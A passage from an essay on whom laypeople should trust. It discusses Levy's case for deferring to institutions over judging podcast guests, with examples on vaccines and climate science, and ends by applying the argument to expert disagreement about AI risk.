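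Levy argues that people use these tests to extend trust they already have. Those who trust mainstream universities trust the experts those universities employ, and those who distrust them find other experts with impressive titles. One of his examples is Malone, whose real scientific credentials helped opponents of the coronavirus vaccines. Looking at motives doesn't settle such disputes either. Climate scientists accuse their critics of serving oil companies, and the critics reply that scientists depend on grants. Levy thinks the oil money is far more corrupting, but he argues that a novice who is truly unsure can't establish this without help.

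On this view, listeners do better to find out what trustworthy scientific bodies say than to study how a guest handled a difficult question. Institutions can run checks that no listener has time for. Sperber and colleagues describe peer review, professional qualifications and courtroom procedure as organized forms of vigilance. They also warn that some institutions protect a dogma or an established authority instead of the truth.

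Deferring to health authorities would have protected Rogan's listeners from Malone's claims about vaccines. It would have served them less well in February 2020, when Fauci was still reassuring the public. Institutions can be slow, so the first warning may come from outside them. But a listener who believed every guest who claimed to be ahead of the authorities would believe many who were wrong.

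Levy admits that his advice is also hard to follow for anyone who already trusts the wrong institutions. He therefore wants society to make the signs of trustworthiness more reliable. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, governments passed laws and merchants formed trade associations to vouch for quality. Levy wants something similar for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are easier to find than charlatans. He concedes that whoever runs such a system will be tempted to abuse it.

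Deferring to experts on AI is difficult because researchers disagree about the danger and companies hold much of the evidence. A listener could start from the range of opinion in surveys and adjust only slightly after a single interview, unless an insider reveals a specific fact that outsiders didn't know. If investigators or other employees later confirm that fact, listeners no longer have to rely on their own or the host's impression of the guest.
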